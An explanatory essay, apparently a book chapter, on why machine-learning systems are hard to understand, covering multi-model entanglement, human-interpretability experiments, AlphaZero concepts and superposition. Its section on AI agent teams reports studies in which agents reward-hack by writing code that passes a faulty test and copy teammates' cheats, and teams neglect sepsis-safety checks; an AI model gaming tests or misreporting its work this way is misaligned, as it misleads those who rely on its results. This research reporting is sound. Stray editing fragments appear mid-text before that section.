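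A system's good results are evidence only about conditions like those that produced them. The pneumonia models, for instance, passed their tests, and researchers discovered the danger to asthma patients only from a rule they could read. Tests are also poor at ruling out rare failures. If a system fails once in a million cases, it has about a 99 per cent chance of passing 10,000 random tests without a mistake.

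The value of understanding a system therefore depends on what happens when it is wrong. Wood and Rebera imagine a security service whose opaque system flags an unarmed person as a threat. If someone checks the video before anyone acts, they can see that the person is unarmed, and it matters less that nobody could have predicted the error. If the same system controls an autonomous weapon that is out of radio contact, nobody can check its output in time. Wood and Rebera would rely on the training and judgment of the people who decide whether to deploy such a weapon, but those people would have to decide without knowing which mistakes to expect.

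## Why systems of several algorithms are harder to examine

Companies seldom run a single trained model by itself. A search engine or a music service combines many programs, some trained and some written by hand, which use one another's results. Someone could study each program separately and still not know how they behave together. Road traffic has the same property. As the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* points out, adding a road to a network can slow down the traffic as a whole. Inspecting only the new road might not reveal the problem.

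### No single algorithm to open

The anthropologist Nick Seaver studied the people who build such systems. In *Algorithms as culture* (2017), he argues for seeing algorithms as diffuse systems of people and code rather than as closed boxes that critics have to open. According to Quartz's *The biggest buzzword in Silicon Valley doesn't make any sense*, he asked programmers at technology companies about the word "algorithm" and found that even they felt distant from their projects, partly because they often worked on small pieces. They sometimes used the word for whole teams and their decisions.

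Suppose a listener wants to know why a music service played her a certain song. One program may have picked a few hundred candidates and another ranked them. A rule that an employee wrote may have removed a band she had just heard, and an experiment may have given her a different version of the service from her neighbour's. She can't ask for "the algorithm" that chose the song, because no single program did. Pasquale's complaint about secrecy still applies, but if the company ended it, she would receive a large collection of programs, rules and experiments.

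In *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations*, Longo and Kudina (2026) recall the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's story of a visitor who tours Oxford's colleges and libraries and then asks to see the university. They think people make a similar mistake when they expect published code to reveal what a system means politically. The story also fits Seaver's point, but it is less discouraging than it sounds, because the visitor can still inspect the colleges and ask how they work together.

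Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, list ten limits of transparency as a way of holding systems to account. One is that even if a company published its code, training data and test data, readers would have only a snapshot, because the system keeps learning from new data, the company changes the interface, and users come and go. They recommend examining the relations between a system's people, code and institutions rather than looking inside any one part. They end with questions for investigators to ask and leave the method for later work.

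### Entanglement

In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Google engineers Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) describe a problem they call entanglement, which they sum up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A trained model mixes its inputs, so changing one can alter how the model uses all the others.

For example, suppose a model estimates the temperature of a room from two equally good thermometers, with a weight of 0.5 on each. The first thermometer then wears out, and its typical error triples. If the two thermometers' errors are independent, the best weights are now 0.1 for the first and 0.9 for the second. Retraining will therefore move the second thermometer's weight from 0.5 towards 0.9, even though only the first thermometer changed.

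Entanglement also spreads from one model to another. A team may save its model's predictions in a file, and another team may start feeding that file to their own model without telling anyone. When the first team improves its model, the other team's model may get worse, and neither team may know why.

Two models can affect each other without any connection between their software. One might choose the products on a web page while another chooses the reviews beside them. If the first model improves, people click on different things, and the second model learns from those clicks. Sculley and colleagues also describe two investment companies whose models trade on the same market, so an error in one can change what the other buys. Neither company's engineers could see this link in a diagram of their own system.

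Sculley and colleagues also estimate that a mature system may contain at most 5 per cent machine-learning code, with the rest moving data in and out of it. That other code can do great damage. Knight Capital, a trading firm they cite, lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly. Even a perfect explanation of a system's neural network would not help with a failure in the surrounding code.

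"Changing Anything Changes Everything" is an exaggeration, since many changes have no noticeable effect. Sculley and colleagues described their experience and did not measure how often entanglement causes problems.

### A captioning system in three parts

Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, did take measurements, on a system that writes captions for photographs. It has three parts, which run in order:

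1. The detector looks at the photograph and lists the words that seem to apply, each with a score. It knows 1,000 words.
2. The language model turns these words into 500 likely captions. It has no access to the photograph.
3. The reranker compares the captions with the photograph and picks the best one.

In one case, an image-captioning system mentioned a blender that was not in the photograph. The detector had listed "blender" with a low score of 0.57. The language model had then generated an implausible sentence containing the word, and the reranker had chosen that sentence despite the low score. Nushi and colleagues concluded that nobody could determine how much each of the three parts had contributed to the mistake. Improving any one of them might have prevented it, so even an engineer who understood each part perfectly could not attribute the mistake to just one.

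They therefore asked how much the captions would improve if a given part did its job properly. They paid people online to correct the detector's word lists, remove captions that were clumsy or made no sense, and choose the best of the reranker's top ten. They fed each correction back into the system, ran the remaining parts, and asked people to judge the new captions for 1,000 photographs.

| What people corrected | Satisfactory captions |
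| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 57.8% |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector, objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three parts | 86.9% |

Although the system's designers had full access to every part, they misjudged which one mattered more. They expected improvements to the detector to help most, but the reranker turned out to be more important.

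Correcting the activities made the captions slightly worse. The drop from 57.8 to 57.1 per cent is only seven photographs and could be chance, but individual cases show how a correction can do harm. For a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed "computer". When people removed the word, the caption got worse, because the language model gave a low probability to a teddy bear with glasses and produced a sentence about a person instead.

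### How a better part can make a worse system

In a simple example, three models each decide whether a picture contains a cat, and the system goes with the majority. Each model misclassifies ten of 100 pictures, and no two models misclassify the same one. An engineer then replaces one model with a version that misclassifies only five.

| | Wrong before the change | Wrong after the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
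| Model A | Pictures 1–10 | Pictures 11–15 |
| Model B | Pictures 11–20 | Pictures 11–20 |
| Model C | Pictures 21–30 | Pictures 21–30 |
| Majority vote | None | Pictures 11–15 |

Before the change, at least two of the three models were right about each picture, so the majority vote was always correct. The new model A is wrong about five pictures that model B also gets wrong, and together they outvote model C. Model A's accuracy has risen from 90 to 95 per cent, while the system's has fallen from 100 to 95 per cent. Sculley and colleagues warn of this danger in systems that combine several models. The engineer can't see the problem in any one model's accuracy and has to compare which pictures each model gets wrong.

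When one model feeds another, errors can come from a correction that is no longer needed. Suppose a model overestimates every applicant's income by $5,000, and a second model, trained on its estimates, has learned to subtract $5,000. The final figures are right. If someone repairs the first model, the second will keep subtracting, and every figure will be $5,000 too low. Retraining the second model solves the problem, but only if someone knows that the second model exists. Sculley and colleagues say that a long chain of such corrections can lead to a deadlock in which improving any single part harms the system.

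### Counting the combinations

A system with n components has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of components that might affect each other. If an engineer can switch each component on or off, or choose between its old and new versions, there are 2ⁿ combinations to test.

| Components | Pairs | On/off combinations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 | 2⁵ = 32 |
| 20 | 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 | 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 |

A system with 20 components has 19 times as many pairs of components as a system with five, and 32,768 times as many combinations. Nushi and colleagues designed five kinds of correction, which gives 32 combinations, and their main results cover nine of these. They spent $250 on judging captions in their most expensive run. At that price, judging all 32 combinations would cost $8,000, and judging every combination of 20 corrections would cost about $262 million.

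These figures count possible interactions, most of which may be negligible. In the captioning study, correcting the three parts separately raised the share of satisfactory captions by 10.2, 1.5 and 15.8 percentage points, a total of 27.5. Correcting all three together raised it by 29.1 points. Despite the blender and teddy bear example, an engineer could therefore have predicted the combined improvement quite well from the three separate tests.

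Adding components to a system can quickly make it impossible to test every combination, even if people understand each component. However, the number of combinations does not show that a system of several models is harder to understand than one large network. GPT-3's 4.7 million neurons form about 11 trillion pairs, far more than the components of any system that engineers assemble by hand could form.

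### Teams of AI agents

Many newer systems consist of AI agents, which are language models that use tools and carry out tasks with little human direction. The agents read one another's work and messages, so each agent's output becomes part of another's input. Two studies from November 2026 compared agents working in groups with the same models working alone.

text's source title, if any, and the title has none.
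- "The test expected" became "the test required", which avoids treating the test as a person.
</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. Their instructions were to report any task they could not complete and not to tailor their code to particular tests. Some agents cheated by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test required. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

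When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, they could open a shared record of their teammates' earlier submissions. Among agents whose record included a cheat labelled "accepted", 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those whose record held only honest work. Vaid also placed a single cheating agent in networks of 256, where each agent could see the unlabelled code of six neighbours. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, while the others did so 2 per cent of the time.

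Checking each submission did not prevent further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too.

Someone who tested one agent alone would have measured a cheating rate of 7 per cent and had no hint of the 94 per cent. Comparing the agents' weights would not have helped either, because the weights were identical and the agents behaved differently only because they had read different things.

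An inspector can still find this tendency by testing a single agent. In several of the experiments, Vaid used no live team and instead planted a record containing an earlier agent's cheat. Agents also cheated much more often when the instructions said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated. Without it, only 4 of 68 agents with an empty team record did. But an inspector would have to think of showing the agent the right text, and in a real team that text could be anything another agent writes.

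The effect also depends on the model and the task. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where the record contained an accepted cheat. In the large networks, cheating spread on one programming problem, but on another all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

The other study, in *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), compared a single agent with a team of a manager and eight programmers, all running the same model. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

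The teams usually gave up more than single agents. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. How a model behaved alone, or even how a team of its copies behaved on one task, was a poor guide to how a team would behave on another.

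Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for somebody else. The manager divided the job into eight pieces, and the programmers mostly kept to their own. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed sick patients, and to try to fix it. Adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the gap to about four points, so they account for 84 per cent of it.

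Statistical adjustment cannot prove that the behaviours caused the gap. The researchers also used another language model to find the behaviours in the agents' transcripts. They told it each run's result beforehand, which may have influenced its judgments. On the news task, the behaviours explained the gap consistently for only one of the five models. But the sepsis results suggest a failure that nobody could find by inspecting one programmer's work. Each of the eight pieces might be what the manager asked for, and the mistake would be that no agent checked them together.

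### Designs, records and readable messages

In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, Kroll argues that systems like these can be understood, because people build them for a purpose and at some point decide that they are good enough to use. An investigator can ask what the requirements were, which alternatives the designers rejected and how they tested the system. If the records are missing, the investigator can still study the system's inputs, outputs and effects. Kroll does not accept complexity as an excuse, because aircraft makers give strong guarantees of safety even though aircraft are complex. He would call it malpractice if a company could not say why its system is fit for its purpose.

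The sepsis task supports him. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95 per cent of them meant treating at least 27 people. Treatment cost $4,000 per person and discharge cost $500, so the average cost was at least $1,445 per patient, over the limit of $1,000. Anyone who had read the requirements and knew roughly how common sepsis was could have found this conflict without examining the program or the models that wrote it.

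In the study's most reliable remedy, which is close to what Kroll recommends, the manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system and made one programmer responsible for meeting them, with permission to change anyone's code. On the sepsis task, this brought the teams back to the level of single agents. Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help.

Kroll's approach is weaker where the records are wrong. He regards tests as some of the best documentation a system has, but in Vaid's experiments the test was faulty, and the team's record listed cheats as accepted work. An auditor who relied on that record would have counted the cheating as success. Design documents also cannot cover a use that the designers never heard of, such as another team's reliance on their file of predictions. Kroll concedes that the mechanisms of learned systems are generally hard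 to understand, that outsiders often cannot get the design records, and that an audit may not uncover how a system works. He makes a good case that somebody can always be held responsible for a system, but that person may be unable to explain a particular output.

Components often exchange messages that people can read, which is a stronger reason for optimism. Nushi and colleagues could test their corrections because the captioning system's parts pass each other words and sentences, and a person can spot a wrong word in a list and delete it. The layers of GPT-3, by contrast, pass each other lists of 12,288 numbers. A single network that went straight from photograph to caption would have no list of words to correct, so the three-part system is easier to examine in this respect. Adding a component gives an inspector more to check, but dividing one large network's job among several components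 may make the job easier to understand if their messages are readable.

Agents produce even more text to read, and Srinivasan and colleagues traced the missing checks through the agents' transcripts, not their weights. But a transcript may leave out the real reason for a decision. Vaid's agents often wrote that they had copied a cheat because the team had accepted it. Vaid trusted these explanations less than experiments that changed only the record's description of the cheat. In one experiment, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96 to 68 per cent when Vaid added a single line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater.

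## Experiments on how much people can follow

A person can correct a list of words more easily than a list of 12,288 numbers, but a model meant to be readable is only useful if people can follow it. Researchers often assumed that they could. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) observe in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* that people who proposed such models commonly just said the results made sense to them. In the late 2010s, several groups ran large experiments to find out what readers could do.

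### Working through a model by hand

For *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a simple addition test and said they had really tried. Each person worked through a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network with a few neurons. The models classified made-up data with two to five inputs, so outside knowledge didn't help. For the regression and the network, people followed a worksheet that set out the arithmetic line by line, with steps such as multiplying an input by −2.42, adding up a column, and keeping the total if it was above zero.

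People first worked out the model's yes-or-no answer for one input. The researchers then changed the input slightly, for example from −85 to −89, and asked for the new answer. People could still see their earlier calculations but had no blanks to fill in when redoing them. Half of the correct answers were "yes", so someone who guessed would get each question right half the time and both right a quarter of the time.

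| Model | Right on the first input | Right after the change | Right on both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

The most informative figure is the network's 54 per cent, which is not significantly better than guessing after a correction for the number of statistical tests in the study. The participants had every weight in front of them and had just worked through the whole calculation, but most could not say what a small change would do.

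Slack and colleagues also counted the operations each calculation required. In one of their trees, an input that reaches its answer after five questions takes 17 operations, and one that needs ten takes 32. People took longer when there were more operations, and a few spent more than half an hour on a network. Accuracy clearly fell as the number of operations rose for decision trees but not for the other two models, perhaps because those models' calculations varied less in length or because some people had misunderstood the worksheet.

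The researchers suggest that people may struggle with models that need more than about 100 operations. But only the networks needed that many, so the data cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of using a network. Length probably does matter, though, because someone who gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has only a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake.

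### New concepts take longer than extra lines

Counting operations treats them all as equally hard. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) suggested instead counting "cognitive chunks", the basic units of an explanation. A chunk might be a single measurement, or a concept such as "neurological disorder" that covers many diseases.

Lage and colleagues tested this idea with short sets of rules about imaginary aliens. Some rules recommended meals and others recommended medicines. Participants had no prior knowledge of the aliens, so they had to rely on the rules. The researchers varied the number of lines, the length of each line, the number of new concepts and how often the same condition appeared. They recruited 900 people and analysed the results of 367. The others were excluded mainly because they had failed the practice questions, so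 the findings describe people who could already do the task reasonably well.

Each new concept added about six seconds to the time people took to answer correctly. Each extra line added about one second, and each extra item in a rule's conclusion added about two. Repeating a condition had no clear effect. Going from one new concept to five therefore added more than 20 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added about nine.

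The researchers had expected that naming a concept would help. For example, the rules might first define "holiday mood" as "sunny and calm", then use the name in later lines. But people were 8 to 13 seconds slower with named concepts than when the rules spelled out "sunny and calm" each time. Miller's experimenter had been able to remember long strings of digits by naming short groups of them, but he had practised his names, whereas the participants in this study met each concept for the first time and had to look up what it meant. A name probably saves effort only after people have learned it. If so, a description of a neural network in terms of unfamiliar concepts could be short but slow to use at first.

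None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. The instructions told people to put accuracy before speed, so they seem to have coped with harder rules by taking longer. As in the other study, they found it harder to say whether a change to the input would affect the result than to work out a recommendation. They answered the questions about input changes more slowly and made more mistakes on them.

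### Does seeing inside a model help people use it?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, gave people a task closer to a real decision, estimating the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. They ran four experiments with 3,800 participants. The model was a weighted sum of either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some participants saw the weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, and others saw only the model's estimate. The researchers chose apartments for which the two models gave almost identical estimates, so any difference between the groups came from how the model was presented.

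In the first experiment, 998 people had a model and 252 worked without one. Those with a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. People who could see the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions most accurately, as the researchers had expected.

People who could see the small model's weights were no more willing to follow it. On ordinary apartments, their estimates were as far from the model's as those of people given the eight-feature model with its weights hidden. People's adjustments made the model's predictions worse on average, so following it more closely would have helped. People did report more confidence in the small visible model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this difference was not statistically significant in the second experiment.

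The last apartment tested whether people would notice a mistake. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it much too high because each bathroom added $350,000, regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see this weight stayed closer to the inflated price than people who could not, even though seeing it might have helped them spot the problem.

The researchers got the same result when they divided all the prices by ten to rule out confusion about New York's property market. In a third experiment, people wrote down their own estimates for every apartment before they saw the model, and seeing the weights was no longer a disadvantage. The disadvantage returned in the fourth experiment, except among people who also saw a message in red saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

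Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think people overlooked the odd apartment because the weights gave them too much to look at. They also considered another explanation. People who could see the weights guessed correctly that the model would predict a high price, and this guess may have raised their own estimates. This cannot fully explain the result, because the disadvantage remained in the fourth experiment, which left out the guessing stage.

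Visible weights did help the researchers themselves, who noticed the large weight on bathrooms and invented an apartment that would expose it. Being able to read the asthma rule similarly helped the doctors in the pneumonia project. Both groups were experts examining a model for faults, while the participants were trying to price an apartment. A readable model may be more useful to someone who inspects it before use than to someone who consults it case by case.

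However, even experts can misunderstand interpretability tools. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues studied how data scientists used such tools, including SHAP. The data scientists trusted the tools too much and often misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

### From a few dozen weights to billions

The apartment models had at most eight weights, and the networks on the worksheets had a few dozen. The results on hand calculation still apply to larger models, because a longer calculation gives people more chances to make mistakes. If people do badly with about 100 operations, nobody will work through the 175 billion multiplications that GPT-3 needs for each token.

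The results do not extend so easily to other kinds of understanding. Most participants were members of the public who earned a few dollars for less than an hour's work. Nobody had a month to study a model, run it on inputs they chose, or write a program to search it for patterns. Their mistakes therefore do not show the limit of what a team of specialists could learn about a language model. The experiments also could not show whether a large model has a good short description, because the researchers gave people models that were already short.

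In the apartment study, people had a complete and correct account of the model in two weights and a constant, and it did not improve their decisions. Even if someone found an accurate and readable account of a language model, it might draw attention away from the case in which the model is wrong. The only way to find out is to test the account with the people who will use it.

### A chip whose design is known

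Specialists such as chip engineers rarely calculate every step, because they know what each unit of the machine does. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested whether the standard methods of brain research could discover such units in a chip. Lillicrap and Kording later argued that trained networks have no short description, but a chip does have one, so Jonas and Kording could check the methods' results against the right answer.

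"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" used a simulation of the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers such as the Apple I. The chip has 3,510 transistors, which are tiny switches, and the simulation recorded the state of each one while the chip started up three games: *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Any computer science student can learn how the chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and sends numbers from small stores called registers to a unit that does arithmetic. That unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

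In one experiment, Jonas and Kording disabled each of the chip's transistors in turn, much as neuroscientists study what happens when part of a brain is damaged. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling some of the others stopped only one game. Those transistors carry out simple operations, such as part of an addition, that only that game needed at that point, but a neuroscientist might wrongly conclude from the result that the chip has a "Donkey Kong transistor".

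The other methods had similar problems:

| Method | Result | What engineers know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sort transistors by their connections | Several types of transistor | There is only one physical type |
| Compare each transistor's switching with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors respond strongly to brightness | None of these is directly related to it |
| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the calculation |
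| Test whether past activity in one region helps to predict another | In *Pitfall*, the accumulator, which holds the latest result, does not affect the other registers | It does affect them |
| Summarise all the activity with six patterns | Some patterns match the chip's clock and its signal for reading or writing memory | The match is real but reveals little about how the chip processes information |

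Some of the findings were true, but together they fell far short of the student's account of fetching, decoding and adding. The simulation produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second, so a shortage of data was not the cause. The researchers could also change anything in the chip and had complete access to it, as the owner of a neural network has to its weights.

The study suggests that researchers who use similar methods on neural networks, such as switching off a neuron to see what goes wrong or looking for inputs that excite it, may wrongly conclude that they have found the neuron's purpose. But the methods also failed to find an organisation that was definitely there, so if they fail on a neural network, this is little evidence that the network has no organisation.

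Jonas and Kording acknowledge that their experiment was limited. The three video games they used rely on many of the chip's functions at once, and the simulation was too slow for anyone to play them for long. If the chip had repeated a single sum, disabling transistors might have revealed which ones did the adding. People who study neural networks can design inputs to test a single function in this way.

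### A worm with 302 neurons

The worm *C. elegans* is a common example of a system that people have mapped but not understood. The blogger James Henry (2026) points out in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain* that scientists have had the complete wiring diagram of its 302 neurons since the 1980s and still argue about what it does and why. If 302 neurons are this hard to understand, GPT-3's 4.7 million artificial ones may seem hopeless.

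The comparison is less discouraging than it looks because, as Jonas and Kording explain, a wiring diagram shows which neurons connect to which but not how each connection turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. They could simulate the chip from its wiring only because they already knew how a transistor behaves. A map of a neural network without its weights would be similarly incomplete. The owner of a language model has the weights and can run an exact copy, which worm researchers cannot do with a map alone. A worm's neuron is also a living cell with complicated chemistry, while an artificial neuron follows a one-line formula.

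Henry instead uses the worm to argue that incomplete understanding is normal in a young field and does not make either the worm or a language model a black box. This is partly a disagreement about words, since he uses "black box" for systems that people cannot look into. But time alone may not be enough to bring understanding. Biologists have had a complete diagram of the worm's connections for about 40 years, and most of the explaining is still to be done.

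### Chess grandmasters who studied AlphaZero

The best evidence that people can learn something from inside a large network comes from chess. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned the game without human examples and plays far better than any person. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched its network for ideas that human players did not already use, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

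The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, meaning a set of weights for summing the activations into a single score. To find one, they compared the sequence of moves AlphaZero rated best from a given position with a worse sequence it had also evaluated. They then looked for a direction that gave the better sequence a higher score than the worse one at every step.

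Suppose a layer had only two neurons. Their activations are (3, 1) and then (4, 2) along the preferred sequence, and (1, 1) and then (2, 3) along the worse one. A direction that counts only the first neuron works because it scores the preferred sequence higher at both steps, 3 against 1 and then 4 against 2. Counting only the second neuron fails because the worse sequence scores higher at the second step, 3 against 2. One of the real layers has 16,384 neurons, and the method favours directions that use few of them.

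The researchers considered a direction worth teaching only if they could teach it to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero and it fitted AlphaZero's own games better than games between grandmasters. Fewer than two in 100 directions passed both tests.

For each of the remaining concepts, the researchers collected positions in which the concept seemed to guide AlphaZero's play, and used them as puzzles. The grandmasters first tried some puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

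| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved, though the fourth solved only one more puzzle than before. Results got better on eight of the study's 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

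In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, then retreated to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the opponent's king so much that White could later give up the queen, the most valuable piece, for a bishop and a knight. Without that weakness, the sacrifice would have lost the game. The grandmaster had solved none of the four puzzles on this concept, but solved two of four new ones after studying AlphaZero's solutions.

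Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept because it had only four participants. All four studied AlphaZero's solutions, so there was no comparison group that practised without them. Some of the later puzzles may have been easier, and the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. The researchers think learning to look for stranger moves would have a weaker effect in elite players, who search for unusual ideas all the time, but they cannot say how much it contributed.

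It is also unclear what the grandmasters understood. They were shown only examples of each concept, without a name or description. Their comments show that they could follow the plans, and one called an idea useful but "not natural". But the researchers admit that they themselves could not easily say what the examples of a concept had in common. A player might learn to find such moves without being able to state the principle behind them.

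Still, the result suggests that people can learn some of the concepts in a network that go beyond existing human knowledge. Burrell's digit network divided up its task in a way that matched nothing people had a name for. The chess concepts had no names either, but the grandmasters apparently learned some of them from a few examples each. They learned much more about chess than about AlphaZero, though. They could not have used those lessons to predict when the program would blunder, and the study covered only 13 of the unknown number of concepts in the network.

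Findings from another chess network suggest that many of the other concepts may be unfamiliar. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a 270-million-parameter model that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented human ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy. Accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 per cent in deeper layers, which contribute more to the model's playing strength.

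### Solutions that physicists cannot follow

Chess players can benefit from an idea they cannot put into words, but scientists usually want to understand the ideas they use. Mario Krenn, who researches AI for physics at the University of Tübingen, expects that computers will probably soon produce solutions physicists no longer understand. He calls this the "dystopia of future science" and considers it unacceptable because the goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles. MIT Technology Review published his warning in November 2026 in an excerpt from Grace Huckins's book *The Prediction Revolution*, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026).

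Been Kim, who co-wrote the AlphaZero study, wants to pass on to people at least some of what networks learn. Science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and a physicist who could apply a network's method but not explain it to colleagues would probably be dissatisfied. Still, Krenn thinks new tools, possibly based on AI themselves, could help break such methods into pieces small enough for people to manage.

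## Whether single neurons can be read, from 2020

A single neuron is the smallest piece of a network that someone might hope to understand. If every neuron had one job that people could name, a large network would be like the counting network with millions more parts. In 2020 some researchers thought many neurons did have such a job. By 2023 most of the field had concluded that hardly any did, and in 2026 several groups argued that this pessimism was mistaken.

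### Curves, cars and cats

In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues studied InceptionV1, a 2014 network that labels photographs. They made the speculative claim that such networks consist of features people can understand. Some neurons in early layers detected edges and curves, and some in later layers detected wheels or floppy ears. Many neurons were puzzling at first, but the researchers reported that they usually found a simple explanation.

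The connections between neurons made sense too. A neuron that detected cars drew on earlier neurons that detected wheels and windows, so a reader could follow a small part of the calculation as a circuit. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* sorted the neurons in those layers into families, such as a dozen neurons that detect the same feature in different orientations or colours, so that one description covers the whole family. Similar families turned up in other vision models, so they were not an accident of one training run.

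Some neurons, however, were polysemantic, meaning they responded to several unrelated things. The most famous one responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Such neurons make circuits hard to trace. If a later neuron has a large weight on the cat-and-car neuron, a researcher can't tell from the weight alone whether the connection has to do with cats, cars or both. In InceptionV1's last layer, hardly any neurons were easy to interpret. *Zoom In* also showed a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread its signal over several neurons that otherwise detected dogs.

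### Storing three features in two numbers

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing the features with overlapping patterns of activity. A small example shows that features can overlap in this way without getting hopelessly mixed up.

Suppose a network has to record whether a picture contains a cat, a car or a boat, and has only two numbers to do it with. It can represent each feature as an arrow on a flat surface, with 120 degrees between any two arrows:

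- cat: (1, 0)
- car: (−0.5, 0.87)
- boat: (−0.5, −0.87)

If the picture contains several of these things, the network adds their numbers together. To read out a feature, it multiplies the stored numbers by that feature's numbers, entry by entry, and adds up the products. When only one feature is present, reading it out gives 1, and reading out either of the others gives −0.5. The activation function max(0, z) then sets negative results to zero.

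| In the picture | Stored numbers | Readout for cat, car, boat | After cutting negatives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Cat and car | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Cat, car and boat | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The network reads out a single feature perfectly. Two features together come out at half strength, and three cancel one another completely.

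Whether this helps the network depends on how often the features occur together. If each of the three appears independently in 1 per cent of pictures, only about 1 per cent of the pictures that contain at least one feature contain two or more, so the network can store the third with almost no loss. If each appears in half of all pictures, the figure is 57 per cent, and the network would do better to store two features properly and leave out the third.

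Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained tiny networks and found that gradient descent did produce such arrangements. The features formed triangles, pentagons and tetrahedrons, and the networks could even do some calculations on features stored this way. Whether a network used superposition changed abruptly as conditions varied, which the researchers compared to a phase change, such as water freezing. But they warned that it is very unclear which of these findings carry over to real networks.

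Superposition would make it hard to interpret neurons one at a time. The first of the two stored numbers changes for cats, cars and boats. The network would work just as well if we swapped the boat's numbers with the cat's, so we can't learn how the network represents the world from the combination of things that a number responds to. Researchers would have to separate the features before studying them.

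A polysemantic neuron is not proof of superposition, however. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that superposition requires more features than dimensions. Suppose a network stores only two features across two neurons, cat as (1, 1) and car as (1, −1). Each neuron responds to both features, so each looks polysemantic. But the features don't interfere, and the network can read both exactly even when they occur together. The later dispute is partly about whether a neuron that responds to several things is evidence of superposition.

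### The low scores of 2023

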